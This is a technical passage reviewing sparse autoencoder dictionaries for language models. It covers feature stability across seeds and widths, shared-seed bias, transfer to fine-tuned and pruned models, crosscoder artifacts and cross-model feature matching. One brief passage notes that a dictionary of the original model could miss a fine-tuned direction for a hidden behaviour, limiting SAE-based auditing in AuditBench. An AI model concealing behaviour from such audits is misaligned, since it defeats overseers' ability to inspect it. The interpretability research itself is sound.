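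The team then tested how much each kind of feature contributes by setting randomly chosen features to zero in the reconstruction. Unstable features are active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones, and less often take very large values, so the team removed four unstable features for every stable one to compensate. Removing the unstable features still changed explained variance and next-token loss only slightly, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

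The two kinds of feature also respond to different things. Automatic labels for unstable features often describe spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor", while labels for stable features more often describe phrases or the role of a word in its sentence. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4% of the labels for unstable features and 32% of those for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 could distinguish the two kinds with 88% accuracy.

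The features that are hardest to find again are mostly the ones that contribute least, so a plain match rate may understate how much two dictionaries agree on what affects the model's predictions. Weighting each feature by its contribution to the reconstruction would measure this agreement better.

Two features that point in nearly the same direction may not have the same effect. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes an output test that compares the effects of removing each feature in a matched pair. It suggests reporting how many pairs pass this test alongside how many have a high cosine similarity. On DINOv2, a vision model, the share of pairs that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11. It is an open question whether models trained for other purposes show the same pattern.

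### Different directions in the same space

An unstable feature may be missing from another run because that run ignores part of the activation, or because it describes the same part with different directions. Take a three-dimensional part of the activation space. One run could use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another could use these:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3)

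Each run has three feature vectors of length one. The highest cosine between a vector from one run and a vector from the other is 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 the runs share no features, even though each set spans the whole space.

Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2. The subspace that best fitted the directions of one run's unstable features also fitted those of other runs well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one run worked almost as well on another.

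The agreement is looser than in the three-dimensional example. By the team's measure, the unstable features occupy the equivalent of 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. A random 450-dimensional subspace would capture 59% of the squared length of a typical direction, so finding the same subspace twice is much weaker evidence than finding the same feature twice.

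The team also built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. Crowding many features into a small subspace is therefore enough to cause instability. Gerasimov and colleagues add that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

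### Beyond GPT-2, and on models that learned nothing

Gerasimov and colleagues also measured reappearance in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, at three layers and three dictionary widths per model. All the dictionaries contained both stable and unstable features. In Gemma, between 0.5% and 4.2% of features were unstable and 48% to 68% were stable. In Pythia, the unstable share was usually between 5% and 14% but reached 47% in the widest dictionary at layer 7.

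Greater width reduced agreement in Paulo and Belrose's tests, but not always in this study. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% as the width rose from 16,384 to 65,536. A match rate from one layer or width therefore may not apply to another. The team did not test a Llama model, and the experiments on removing features and comparing subspaces used only GPT-2.

Checking whether features reappear across dictionaries can reveal a problem that automatic labels miss. Labels can score well even for a model with random weights, so *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* recommends routine comparisons with such models. When Gerasimov and colleagues made this comparison with GPT-2, dictionaries for the random model could still get high label scores, but very few of their features were stable across seeds, while those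 for the trained model kept a large stable group over a wide range of cosine thresholds.

A feature's stability across seeds is thus better evidence than a good label that it reflects something the model has learned. A random model is also a useful control for comparisons between models. If a matching method finds nearly as many counterparts in a random model as in a trained one, the matches probably come from the text or the method.

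### Dictionaries of different widths

Changing the width adds another source of disagreement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and two Gemma Scope dictionaries. They asked whether the extra features in a wide dictionary add information or only describe the same information differently.

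Their test, SAE stitching, adds a feature from the wider dictionary to the narrower one. It is unrelated to stitching two models together. If the reconstruction improves, the feature supplies information the narrower dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the narrower dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

In GPT-2, features in the wider dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction if their cosine similarity to every feature in the narrower one was below 0.7. By this threshold, 657 of the 1,536 features in one dictionary were new compared with the dictionary half its size. One of them is active on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the closest features in the narrower dictionary is only about 0.3. When this feature was active, the narrower dictionary's error rose by 0.59, about twice the increase for the wider one.

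For the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the team chose a threshold of 0.4 after exploratory analysis. A feature whose closest match in the other dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.5 would count as new in GPT-2 but not in Gemma, so a threshold chosen for one model needs to be tested before it is used on another.

Other features in the wide dictionaries had high cosine similarity with several features in the narrower one. This suggests that they were combinations of those features, like a single "blue square" feature in place of separate features for blue and square.

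To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, treating each direction as an activation. This "meta-SAE" described each direction with about four of its 2,304 features. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Its features resembled those of an ordinary dictionary of similar width, which supports the idea that wide dictionaries partly recombine the features of narrow ones. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

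Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several widths for a given task. Dictionaries of different widths trained on two models can therefore disagree even if the models represent everything identically. An Einstein feature in one model might correspond to several active features in the other, and one-to-one matching would miss this.

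### Dictionaries that start from the same seed

Sharing a random seed can also make dictionaries agree more than they otherwise would. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them, in personal communication, that it had used the same seed for every dictionary in Gemma Scope. If so, feature 500, for example, may have started out pointing in the same direction in dictionaries for different layers.

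The effect can be large enough to create false matches. Suppose two features start from the same direction s, of length one. Training adds 0.6u to one and 0.6v to the other, where s, u and v are perpendicular and of length one. The features have learned nothing in common, but their cosine is still high:

1 / (1 + 0.6²) = 0.74

They would pass the usual threshold of 0.7 purely because of their shared start. Paulo and Belrose think the seed probably also explains the positive results of Balagansky and colleagues, who used the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers.

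Some of these matches may still be real, since neighbouring layers share much of what is in the residual stream. Separating this cause from the effect of a shared seed would require dictionaries that started from different seeds, which Gemma Scope apparently doesn't include.

Brzozowski and Chung show that the effect can also be strong in archetypal SAEs, an earlier proposal for making dictionaries more stable. These SAEs build every direction as a weighted average of representative activations. In the original experiments, all runs started from the same representative activations, so their dictionaries were identical before training.

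On Pythia-160M, Brzozowski and Chung found that two archetypal SAEs agreed more closely than two ordinary TopK SAEs because the archetypal ones shared a start. The average distance between matched directions, defined as one minus the cosine, was 0.17 for the archetypal SAEs and 0.20 for the ordinary ones with random starts. When the ordinary SAEs were given the same shared start, the distance fell to 0.11. In a separate experiment, both kinds started from random directions, and after 50 million tokens the average distance to the nearest neighbour was about 0.17 for ordinary SAEs and 0.35 for archetypal ones.

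They recommend measuring the distance throughout training. If two runs start far apart and move closer, training on the data is bringing them to similar features, but agreement between runs that started close together and stayed there is not evidence of this. The same caution applies to the paired dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, because each chat dictionary began as a copy of the base one.

### Making dictionaries more reproducible

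The most direct remedy is to train several dictionaries and keep the features they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 features most likely to reappear. After brief further training on about 2 million tokens, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and had far fewer unstable features. Its best single features classified texts slightly better (0.673 versus 0.656), and its labels scored higher (0.850 versus 0.818).

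Further training made some of the chosen features less likely to reappear, which suggests that less stable directions help somewhat with reconstruction. The method's main drawback is that it requires several complete runs, although a modest number was enough to remove most unstable features.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, instead change how a single dictionary is trained. If one feature, with detector e and direction d, perfectly reconstructs an activation x without a bias, then x = f d, where the feature's value f is the dot product e · x. Substituting f d for x gives f = f (e · d), so e · d must equal 1. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this, and in many dictionaries the product is near zero for a substantial group of features. Aligned training fixes the product at 1 for every feature.

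On Gemma 2 2B, this brought TopK dictionaries from different seeds closer together throughout training. It also improved reconstruction and nearly eliminated dead features. The tests cover only that model and Pythia-160M, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large Llama model.

The same product may help in judging a dictionary that someone else has published, because computing it requires no second run. In a Pythia dictionary, the product had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely another dictionary reproduced the feature. Brzozowski and Chung also found the two groups, near zero and near one, in Han's dictionary for layer 25 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A value near zero is a reason to doubt that a feature would reappear in another dictionary, but the correlation is too weak for a value near one to show that it would.

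For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a researcher can also compare the layer 19 dictionaries by Goodfire and Arditi. These differ in training text, sparsity method and starting weights, so finding a feature in both is a harder test than finding it in two dictionaries that differ only in seed. If a feature appears in only one, it is hard to tell why, because any of these differences could explain it.

### Whether there are true features to find

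Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space but not a complete and universal list of the features a model uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They report an average similarity of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries for a language model, and argue that researchers should aim for consistency and measure it routinely. They also find that more consistent features have more similar explanations.

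The two groups also report conflicting results. Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than L1, while Song and colleagues found it more consistent in the settings they chose. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung relay Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that dead features explain part of the conflict. Features that never activate have little chance to move towards a common solution, so a method that produces many of them will look less stable unless researchers exclude them. Gerasimov and colleagues' results on GPT-2 support Paulo and Belrose on this point.

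If dictionaries differ between runs, no single one can be treated as a complete inventory, but the difference doesn't show that the model has no definite features. Gerasimov and colleagues used the 20 features in the plane to build their artificial activations, and the SAEs still found different directions each time. Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the model uses the features either. In the toy example with two equally good codes, an L1 penalty would favour the same code in every run, whether or not the model had used it.

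For some concepts there may be no single right set of directions. Leask and colleagues mention an earlier finding that a group of GPT-2 features represents the days of the week as a circle. A circle needs two dimensions, and many pairs of directions describe the same plane equally well, so two dictionaries could divide it differently without either being wrong. Comparing individual features would then show a mismatch, so it is better to compare the planes that the two groups of features span.

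## Using a dictionary on a fine-tuned version of its model

Running one dictionary on both a base model and its fine-tuned version makes it unnecessary to match features between separate dictionaries. Feature 4,051, for example, has the same encoder weights and decoder direction in both runs, so if it responds differently to the same text, the models must differ. The comparison works only if the dictionary also fits the fine-tuned model's activations, and it can't reveal a feature the dictionary doesn't contain.

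### The swap test

In July 2024, four researchers tested how well dictionaries transfer between Mistral-7B and its chat version. They trained a dictionary of about 131,000 features on each model's residual stream before layer 16, then ran both dictionaries on both models. They used text from the Pile, without chat formatting. The results below exclude a few tokens with extremely large activations.

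| Dictionary from | Run on | L0 | Explained variance | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 | 98.71% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 | 98.85% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 | 99.01% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 | 96.82% |

Loss recovered makes the base dictionary look almost perfect on the chat model. The chat model's next-token loss is 1.70 on its own, 1.80 with the base dictionary's reconstruction, and 10.37 with zeros in place of the activation:

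(10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 98.85%

The chat model's own dictionary recovers only 0.16 percentage points more of the loss than the base dictionary does, but this measure doesn't reflect larger differences between them. The base dictionary explains 60.9% of the variance, compared with 69.2% for the chat dictionary, and its squared error is 26% larger. It also activates 126 features per token instead of 101, so a researcher has a quarter more features to read.

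Transfer in the other direction was worse. The chat dictionary more than doubled the delta loss on the base model, from 0.12 to 0.28, so good transfer in one direction is weak evidence of good transfer in the other. A much smaller pair of models, Qwen1.5 0.5B and its chat version, gave similar results.

The researchers also had the chat version of Mistral answer about 50 instructions. On these replies, explained variance was 54.4% with the chat dictionary and 49.7% with the base one. The change of text lowered explained variance more than the change of dictionary did. Loss recovered was still 97.4% for the base dictionary, although using its reconstruction tripled the loss from 0.16 to 0.49.

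Loss was even less informative on the users' instructions, where replacing the activations with the chat dictionary's imperfect reconstructions lowered it by 0.08. Chat training doesn't teach a model to predict the user's words, so the loss on them is hard to interpret. Explained variance still differed between the dictionaries, at 62.6% for the chat one and 52.3% for the base one.

### Extreme tokens and a model that failed

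In the chat version of Mistral, about 0.2% of tokens had activations above the researchers' cutoff, and almost all were start-of-text markers or line breaks. Including these tokens raised the base dictionary's mean squared error on the chat model from 1,327 to 724,350 and lowered explained variance to 32.2%, but loss recovered fell only to 98.38%.

The chat model's own dictionary reconstructed the same tokens well. A dictionary can therefore learn large activations, but what it learns in one model may not fit another. It is best to report tokens with large activations separately.

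Dictionaries failed more generally to transfer between the base and chat versions of the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights differ far more than is usual for such a pair. The researchers think this difference explains the failure. Comparing the weights before reusing a dictionary takes little compute and might reveal such a case.

### Training the dictionary a little further

The researchers repaired the Mistral base dictionary by training it on the chat model's activations for another 5 million tokens. This was 0.6% of the 800 million tokens used to train a dictionary from scratch, but about a tenth of the training steps, because the repair used smaller batches.

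With the extreme tokens included in the test, explained variance rose from 32.2% to 65.4%, close to the 69.4% of the dictionary trained from scratch. L0 fell from 170 to 86, and delta loss fell from 0.14 to 0.11, compared with 0.08 for the one trained from scratch. This was a first attempt with untuned settings, so a better procedure might close more of the gap. The text again came from the Pile, so the result doesn't show how much training on conversations would help.

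McDougall and colleagues used the same approach for the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2. They say it speeds up training and makes it easier to keep sparsity at its target. They also cite the Mistral test as evidence that most features don't need to be replaced.

### Llama dictionaries on Llama chat models

He et al. ran all 64 of their residual-stream dictionaries on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using about 4,000 real chatbot conversations from the public WildChat dataset. They found no marked rise in delta loss or L0 except at the last layer, just before the model turns its activations into a prediction.

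At layer 15, the wide dictionary raised the loss by 0.162 on the base model but only 0.090 on the chat model, at the same L0. He and colleagues think the increase was smaller because the chat tasks are less sensitive to reconstruction errors, so they don't conclude that the dictionary fits the chat model better. The test also didn't include a dictionary trained on the chat model for comparison, and the Mistral results show that delta loss can stay low while explained variance falls.

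Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, made that comparison for six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained TopK dictionaries with 65,536 features at three depths of each base model, using 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama. For the chat models, they trained separate dictionaries on 500 million tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M.

The experiment separates the effect of the text from that of the model. Switching from web text to conversations with the base model raised unexplained variance by about 5%, and then switching to the chat model raised it by another 2–3%. The chat dictionaries did better than the base ones in every setting, by about 9%, although they were trained on only a quarter as much text.

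For the Llama dictionaries, unfamiliar text may therefore be a bigger problem than the fine-tuned weights. The Qwen2.5 results fit the same explanation. Those dictionaries lost very little in either step, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining.

### Mathematics, code and reasoning

*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* tests fine-tuning for purposes other than chat, using a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics problems and a version of the first-generation Gemma 2B trained on Python code. Each test uses one published dictionary for the base model. Arrows in the table point from the base model to the fine-tuned one.

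| | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between the two models' activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| L0 | 83 → 90 | 54 → 85 |
| Explained variance | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.97 → −10.27 |
| Delta loss | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.51 → 4.21 |
| Average correlation of a feature's values in the two models | 0.96 | 0.39 |

An explained variance of −10.27 means the squared error was more than 11 times what always guessing the average activation would give. Another sign of trouble was that 48% of the dictionary's features never activated on the sample from base Gemma, but almost all of them did on the Python version.

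The Python model had also been fine-tuned twice, because its developer started from the chat version. The base dictionary already fit the chat version poorly, so the failure can't be attributed to the Python fine-tuning alone.

The average cosine between activations predicted both outcomes and takes little time to compute. But two pairs of models are too few to show where between 0.67 and 0.96 a dictionary starts to work poorly. Both tests used the dictionaries' original training text, so they don't show how well the dictionaries work on the mathematics and code that people would use these models for.

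Even in Gemma, about 10% of the sampled features had a correlation above 0.8, so a few may still be usable when the dictionary as a whole is not. The features' direct effects on next-token scores had an average correlation of 0.95, but the researchers later warned that this comparison was misleading. It used the same feature directions for both models, so the high correlation mostly reflected how little the final matrix, which turns activations into token scores, had changed.

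Galichin and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Ward and colleagues that base models already contain a direction that induces backtracking, in which a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. Training a model to reason at length strengthens that direction. This suggests that a dictionary trained on the base model could remain useful for the reasoning model, but a result about one direction doesn't show how well the whole dictionary fits the reasoning model.

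The Llama Scope dictionaries run unchanged on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B because it has the same hidden size as Llama-3.1-8B. Dictionaries trained on the distilled model also exist, so a researcher can test transfer directly by repeating the swap test at any site that both sets cover.

### Pruned models

Compression changes a model's weights without being meant to change its behaviour. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, set half of the weights in the attention and MLP blocks of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B to zero. Their method, WANDA, removes the weights with the lowest scores:

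score = size of the weight × size of its input

A weight of 0.1 with an input of size 50 scores 5, while a weight of 1 with an input of size 2 scores 2. WANDA would remove the larger weight first because it contributes less.

They compared the original dictionary with one trained on the pruned model. At layer 12 of Gemma's residual stream, the new dictionary explained slightly more of the variance (88.3% against 86.7%), but the original harmed predictions less, with a delta loss of 0.11 against 0.17. The gap in explained variance was larger on the attention block's output, where the new dictionary explained 85.9% and the original 80.2%.

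Gupte and colleagues also pruned the original dictionary. It explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream with a quarter of its weights removed, and 82.8% with half removed. They conclude that training a new dictionary for every compressed model may be unnecessary.

That seems reasonable for the residual stream, but the study's loss figures for the MLP are hard to use. The model is the same in every row, so the loss without a dictionary should be too, but it is 5.06 in the row for the original dictionary and 3.13 in the others. Part of the case for reuse depends on SCR and TPP, the two measures that Chanin found unreliable. The study did not cover Llama or quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits.

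### What good reconstruction can hide

A dictionary can reconstruct a new feature without containing it. Suppose a dictionary trained on the base model has the directions A = (1, 0) for violence and B = (0, 1) for requests. Chat training then adds a new direction, (0.6, 0.8), that is active when the model is about to refuse. The dictionary reconstructs this direction exactly, as 0.6A + 0.8B, but has no feature for refusal. A researcher reading its output sees violence and a request, and may conclude that chat training added nothing.

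The only sign of this is that two features are active where one would be enough. L0 on Mistral rises from 101 to 126, as one would expect if this happened often, although a general mismatch could also cause the rise.

This matters for auditing because the SAE tool in *AuditBench* relied on a dictionary of the original model. If fine-tuning created a new direction for a hidden behaviour, the tool could only have shown that direction as a mixture of older features.

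Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift. They looked at tokens for which the base and chat activations had a cosine below 0.9, about 13–17% of tokens depending on depth. For these they computed:

explained ratio = squared error of the reconstruction / squared distance between the chat and base activations

The ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. The dictionary had evidently captured some of what was specific to the chat model. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model activates 100 features and 40 are the same, the result is 40 / 160, or 0.25.

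In a case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B, some features from the base model's dictionary responded to harmful requests in the chat model and could be used to control its refusals.

These results show that drift happens, but they don't rule out new features. An explained ratio of 0.5 leaves an error half as large as the whole difference between the models, and that error could contain new features. New features could also contribute to the low overlap. The refusal direction in the toy example would change the list of active features, because the dictionary has to describe it with A and B. To look for new features, a researcher needs a dictionary trained on the chat model.

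### How a crosscoder compares two models

If a separate dictionary is trained on the chat model, its features must again be matched to those in the base dictionary, and a chat feature without a counterpart may be due to the random seed. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it is a single dictionary trained on both models. Researchers at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in 2024, and *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) explains how they work and where they can mislead.

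For each token, the crosscoder takes the activations of both models at the same layer and computes one value per feature:

f = ReLU(e_base · x_base + e_chat · x_chat + b)

Each feature has one detector and one direction for each model. The crosscoder multiplies the shared value f by the base direction to help reconstruct the base activation, and by the chat direction to help reconstruct the chat activation. The original version has this loss:

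loss = ½ base error + ½ chat error + μ × sum over features of f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

Here ‖d_base‖ and ‖d_chat‖ are the lengths of a feature's two directions, and μ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. If a feature is useless for reconstructing the base model, its base direction only adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The relative decoder norm measures this:

relative norm = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / the larger of the two)

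A feature's relative norm is 0.5 if its base and chat directions have equal lengths, and 1 if its base direction has length zero. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" if this value is above 0.9, "shared" if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and "base-only" if it is below 0.1.

### Features that only look new

A feature can have a relative norm of 1 even though the base model represents the same concept. One cause is what Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the feature's value is 1. Directions of length 1 and 0.3 would give a relative norm of 0.85, which is too low for a chat-only feature. But the penalty also affects the base direction. With squared errors and μ = 0.3, the part of the loss that depends on its length a is:

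½ (0.3 − a)² + 0.3a

This is lowest at a = 0, so the crosscoder drops the base direction, the relative norm becomes 1, and the concept looks as if chat training created it.

The other cause is latent decoupling, in which a crosscoder uses two features for one shared concept. Suppose the concept has a value of 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model. One shared feature has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature together have a penalty of 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. Since the loss is no lower with the shared feature, training may produce the pair, and a researcher who looks only at the chat-only feature will think the concept is new to the chat model.

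Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to detect both problems. For each model, they remove a chat-only feature from the reconstruction and find the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the resulting error. Dividing the base model's multiple by the chat model's gives about 0 for a feature that is truly specific to the chat model and about 1 for a shared one. The shrunken concept above would score 0.3, over their cutoff of 0.2. A similar ratio, computed on the reconstructions instead of the errors, detects decoupling.

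Minder and colleagues tested this on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the test. In 109 cases, a chat-only feature's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of a base-only feature, as decoupling would predict. They report similar effects in Llama 3 models.

The remedy is to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which doesn't push useful base directions towards zero and so removes the cause of complete shrinkage. BatchTopK also limits the number of active features, and a decoupled pair uses two where a shared feature uses one. Most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features passed the test, and it found more truly chat-specific features than the L1 version.

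BatchTopK also has a bias, toward features that both models share. A shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so it is chosen over a chat-specific feature that lowers the error by 1 only in the chat model. The crosscoder may therefore miss some chat-specific features. When the team let each model choose its active features separately, more chat-only features appeared, but most of the additional ones were affected by decoupling.

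### What chat training added to Gemma

The chat-specific features that remained mostly concern how to treat a user. Several respond to different grounds for refusal. One is active on a request for bomb-making instructions but not on a hostile remark about French people, and another does the reverse. Others respond to false statements by the user, missing information, questions about the model's feelings, or requests for a summary or an answer of a certain length.

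Minder and colleagues then tested whether these features affect behaviour. In 512 conversations, they added the features' chat directions to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model.

Early in a reply, where the two models differ most, the half of the features with the highest relative norm closed 50% of the gap, while the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the relative norm did not predict which features mattered, and the lower half closed slightly more of the gap. Papers that used the relative norm of an L1 crosscoder to list "new" features therefore need rechecking.

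About 40% of the chat-specific features are active mainly on the chat format's special tokens. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's at only those tokens worked at least as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features. If Llama resembles Gemma in this respect, much of what chat training added is on tokens absent from Llama Scope's training text.

Even the BatchTopK crosscoder, using all its features, closed only 59% of the gap over the whole reply, though it closed 78% early in the reply. Over whole replies, the part of the chat activation it failed to reconstruct was slightly more useful than the part it captured.

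A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that is active on new inputs, because both models share a single value for each feature. If the chat model uses an existing direction on inputs where the base model doesn't, the best solution includes a chat-only feature with that same direction. So the features that Minder and colleagues found may partly be cases of the drift that Galichin and colleagues describe. A chat-only feature shows that the chat model does something on a text that the base model doesn't, but the base model may still have the concept.

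### When to reuse, adapt or retrain

Researchers can reasonably reuse a base model's dictionary on a fine-tuned version to study concepts the base model already had, such as a place or a programming language, if the dictionary passes a check on the new model. They should run the check on the kind of text they want to study, and compare L0 and explained variance with their values on the base model. Loss recovered is not enough on its own. Llama Scope's dictionaries probably pass this check for ordinary words in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every layer except the last. The special tokens of the chat format need a separate check.

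Briefly training the dictionary further on the fine-tuned model is worthwhile if L0 has risen noticeably, explained variance has dropped, or the chat tokens matter to the question. Five million tokens were enough for Mistral at one layer, and conversations are probably better training text than web pages. The extra training may shift the features, so any label that a finding depends on has to be checked again.

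Training a new dictionary is safer when the base model's dictionary fits the fine-tuned model as poorly as it fits the Python version of Gemma. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the dictionaries by Goodfire and Arditi may already cover the layer being studied. But a good dictionary of the fine-tuned model isn't enough to show that fine-tuning created a feature. That also requires a BatchTopK crosscoder trained on both models with conversations in the data, a latent-scaling test of the feature, and an intervention to show that the feature changes what the model does.

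## Matching features between different models

Unlike a base model and its fine-tuned version, unrelated models such as Llama and Qwen don't share a coordinate system for their activations, so a dictionary trained on one can't be used directly on the other. Their tokenizers can also split the same sentence differently. Researchers have tried three ways to match features across such models. The first is to pair features that are active on the same tokens, which doesn't require shared coordinates. The second is to learn a stitch that translates one model's activations into the other's coordinates. The third is to train a crosscoder, a single dictionary for both models.

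### Pairing features by when they are active

To pair features by activity, a researcher runs both models on the same text, records every feature's value at every token, and computes the Pearson correlation for each pair of features:

correlation = average of (f − mean of f)(g − mean of g) / (spread of f × spread of g)

Here f and g are the values of the two features, and the spread is the standard deviation. The correlation does not depend on the scale of either feature. If f is 0, 0, 3, 0, 1 on five tokens and g is 0, 0, 30, 0, 10, the correlation is 1. If g is instead 0, 0, 1, 0, 3, the correlation is only 0.41, although both features are active on the same tokens. Two features for the same subject can therefore have a low correlation just because they are most active on different tokens.

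In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used this method to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with Mamba-130M, which has no attention blocks and instead carries a running state from token to token. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same text, the Pile. The team trained a dictionary of 24,576 features after every block of each model and ran all the dictionaries on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they then took the highest correlation with any Mamba feature.

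These highest correlations averaged 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had one above 0.95. The team also ran two comparisons to estimate how high the average could reasonably be. It was 0.76 with a second Pythia model trained from a different seed, and 0.81 with a second set of dictionaries for the same Pythia model. So most of the gap between 0.74 and 1 remains even when the model is the same. Changing the model's seed lowers the average by 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.02.

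The last figure may be slightly too small. Mamba has 24 blocks and Pythia has 12, so the search in Mamba covered twice as many candidates, which tends to raise the highest correlation found. A model with random weights would also have been a useful control. Wang and colleagues found that features with a correlation near 1 typically respond to single tokens, such as a particular word, suffix or punctuation mark, and dictionaries for an untrained model might match on some of these too.

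Features for more complex patterns mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and those with the lowest correlations were usually uninterpretable. A fixed cutoff such as 0.9 would therefore keep the punctuation features but lose many of the concepts researchers care about. A better method is to compare each feature's correlation across models with its correlation across seeds. For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the two were nearly equal.

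Individual neurons showed almost no similarity between the two models, so the agreement appears only after the dictionaries have separated the activations into features.

### Comparing how the paired features are arranged

Paired features could still be arranged differently in the two models. For example, the directions for Monday and Tuesday might be close together in one model and far apart in the other. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features by correlation and then compared the arrangements with two scores.

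Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distance between every pair of features within each model, then checks whether the distances rank in the same order in both models. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) is more permissive. It keeps the main directions of variation in each set of features and finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the two sets. An SVCCA score can therefore be high even if one arrangement is a stretched version of the other.

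For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195. Shuffling the pairs at random lowered these scores to 0.009 and 0.0004. The pairing clearly matters, but the low RSA means distances between features agree only weakly. A linear map can align much of the two feature arrangements, which is encouraging for stitching, but neither is a rotated copy of the other.

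These scores describe only a selected part of each dictionary. Before computing them, Lan and colleagues removed pairs whose strongest examples were mostly punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers. They also required the two features to share a word among their five strongest tokens, and dropped features that had been matched to several others. About 20% of the pairs typically remained. The first of these filters raised the scores considerably, perhaps because it removed many bad matches.

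The team also compared two Llama models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 25. Only 7% of the Llama 3.1 features passed the filters. Their average correlation was 0.66 and their SVCCA was 0.3, similar to the scores for late layers in Gemma and Pythia. It is hard to tell what lowered the score because the models differ in version and chat training, and the dictionaries differ in width (65,536 and 32,768 features) and sparsity method. The test also used only 10,000 tokens, so rare features had little chance to appear.

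SVCCA scores also depend on the number of features compared. Between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, 24 features for emotions scored 0.83, and random pairings of them scored 0.15. Random pairings of 228 features for time scored only 0.05, so a small group's score should be compared with random pairings of the same features. Between the first-generation Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, features for emotions, time and the calendar scored significantly higher than random pairings. Features for countries scored 0.39 and their random pairings scored 0.17, but with only 21 features the difference was not statistically significant.

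Features in two models can have correlated activations but be arranged differently within each model. In some layer pairs, the average correlation was about 0.6, while SVCCA, which compares the arrangements, was only 0.03. Correlation alone is therefore not enough evidence for using a feature's direction in another model, for example to steer it.

### Choosing the layers

Every method requires choosing which layers to compare, and a poor choice can hide a match. Wang and colleagues searched all layers and found that relative depth was a good predictor of where a feature's best match would be. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its best match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. Lan and colleagues compared dictionaries from every pair of layers in Pythia and several Gemma pairs, and found that middle layers matched best. The earliest layer never matched another model's layers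 better than chance.

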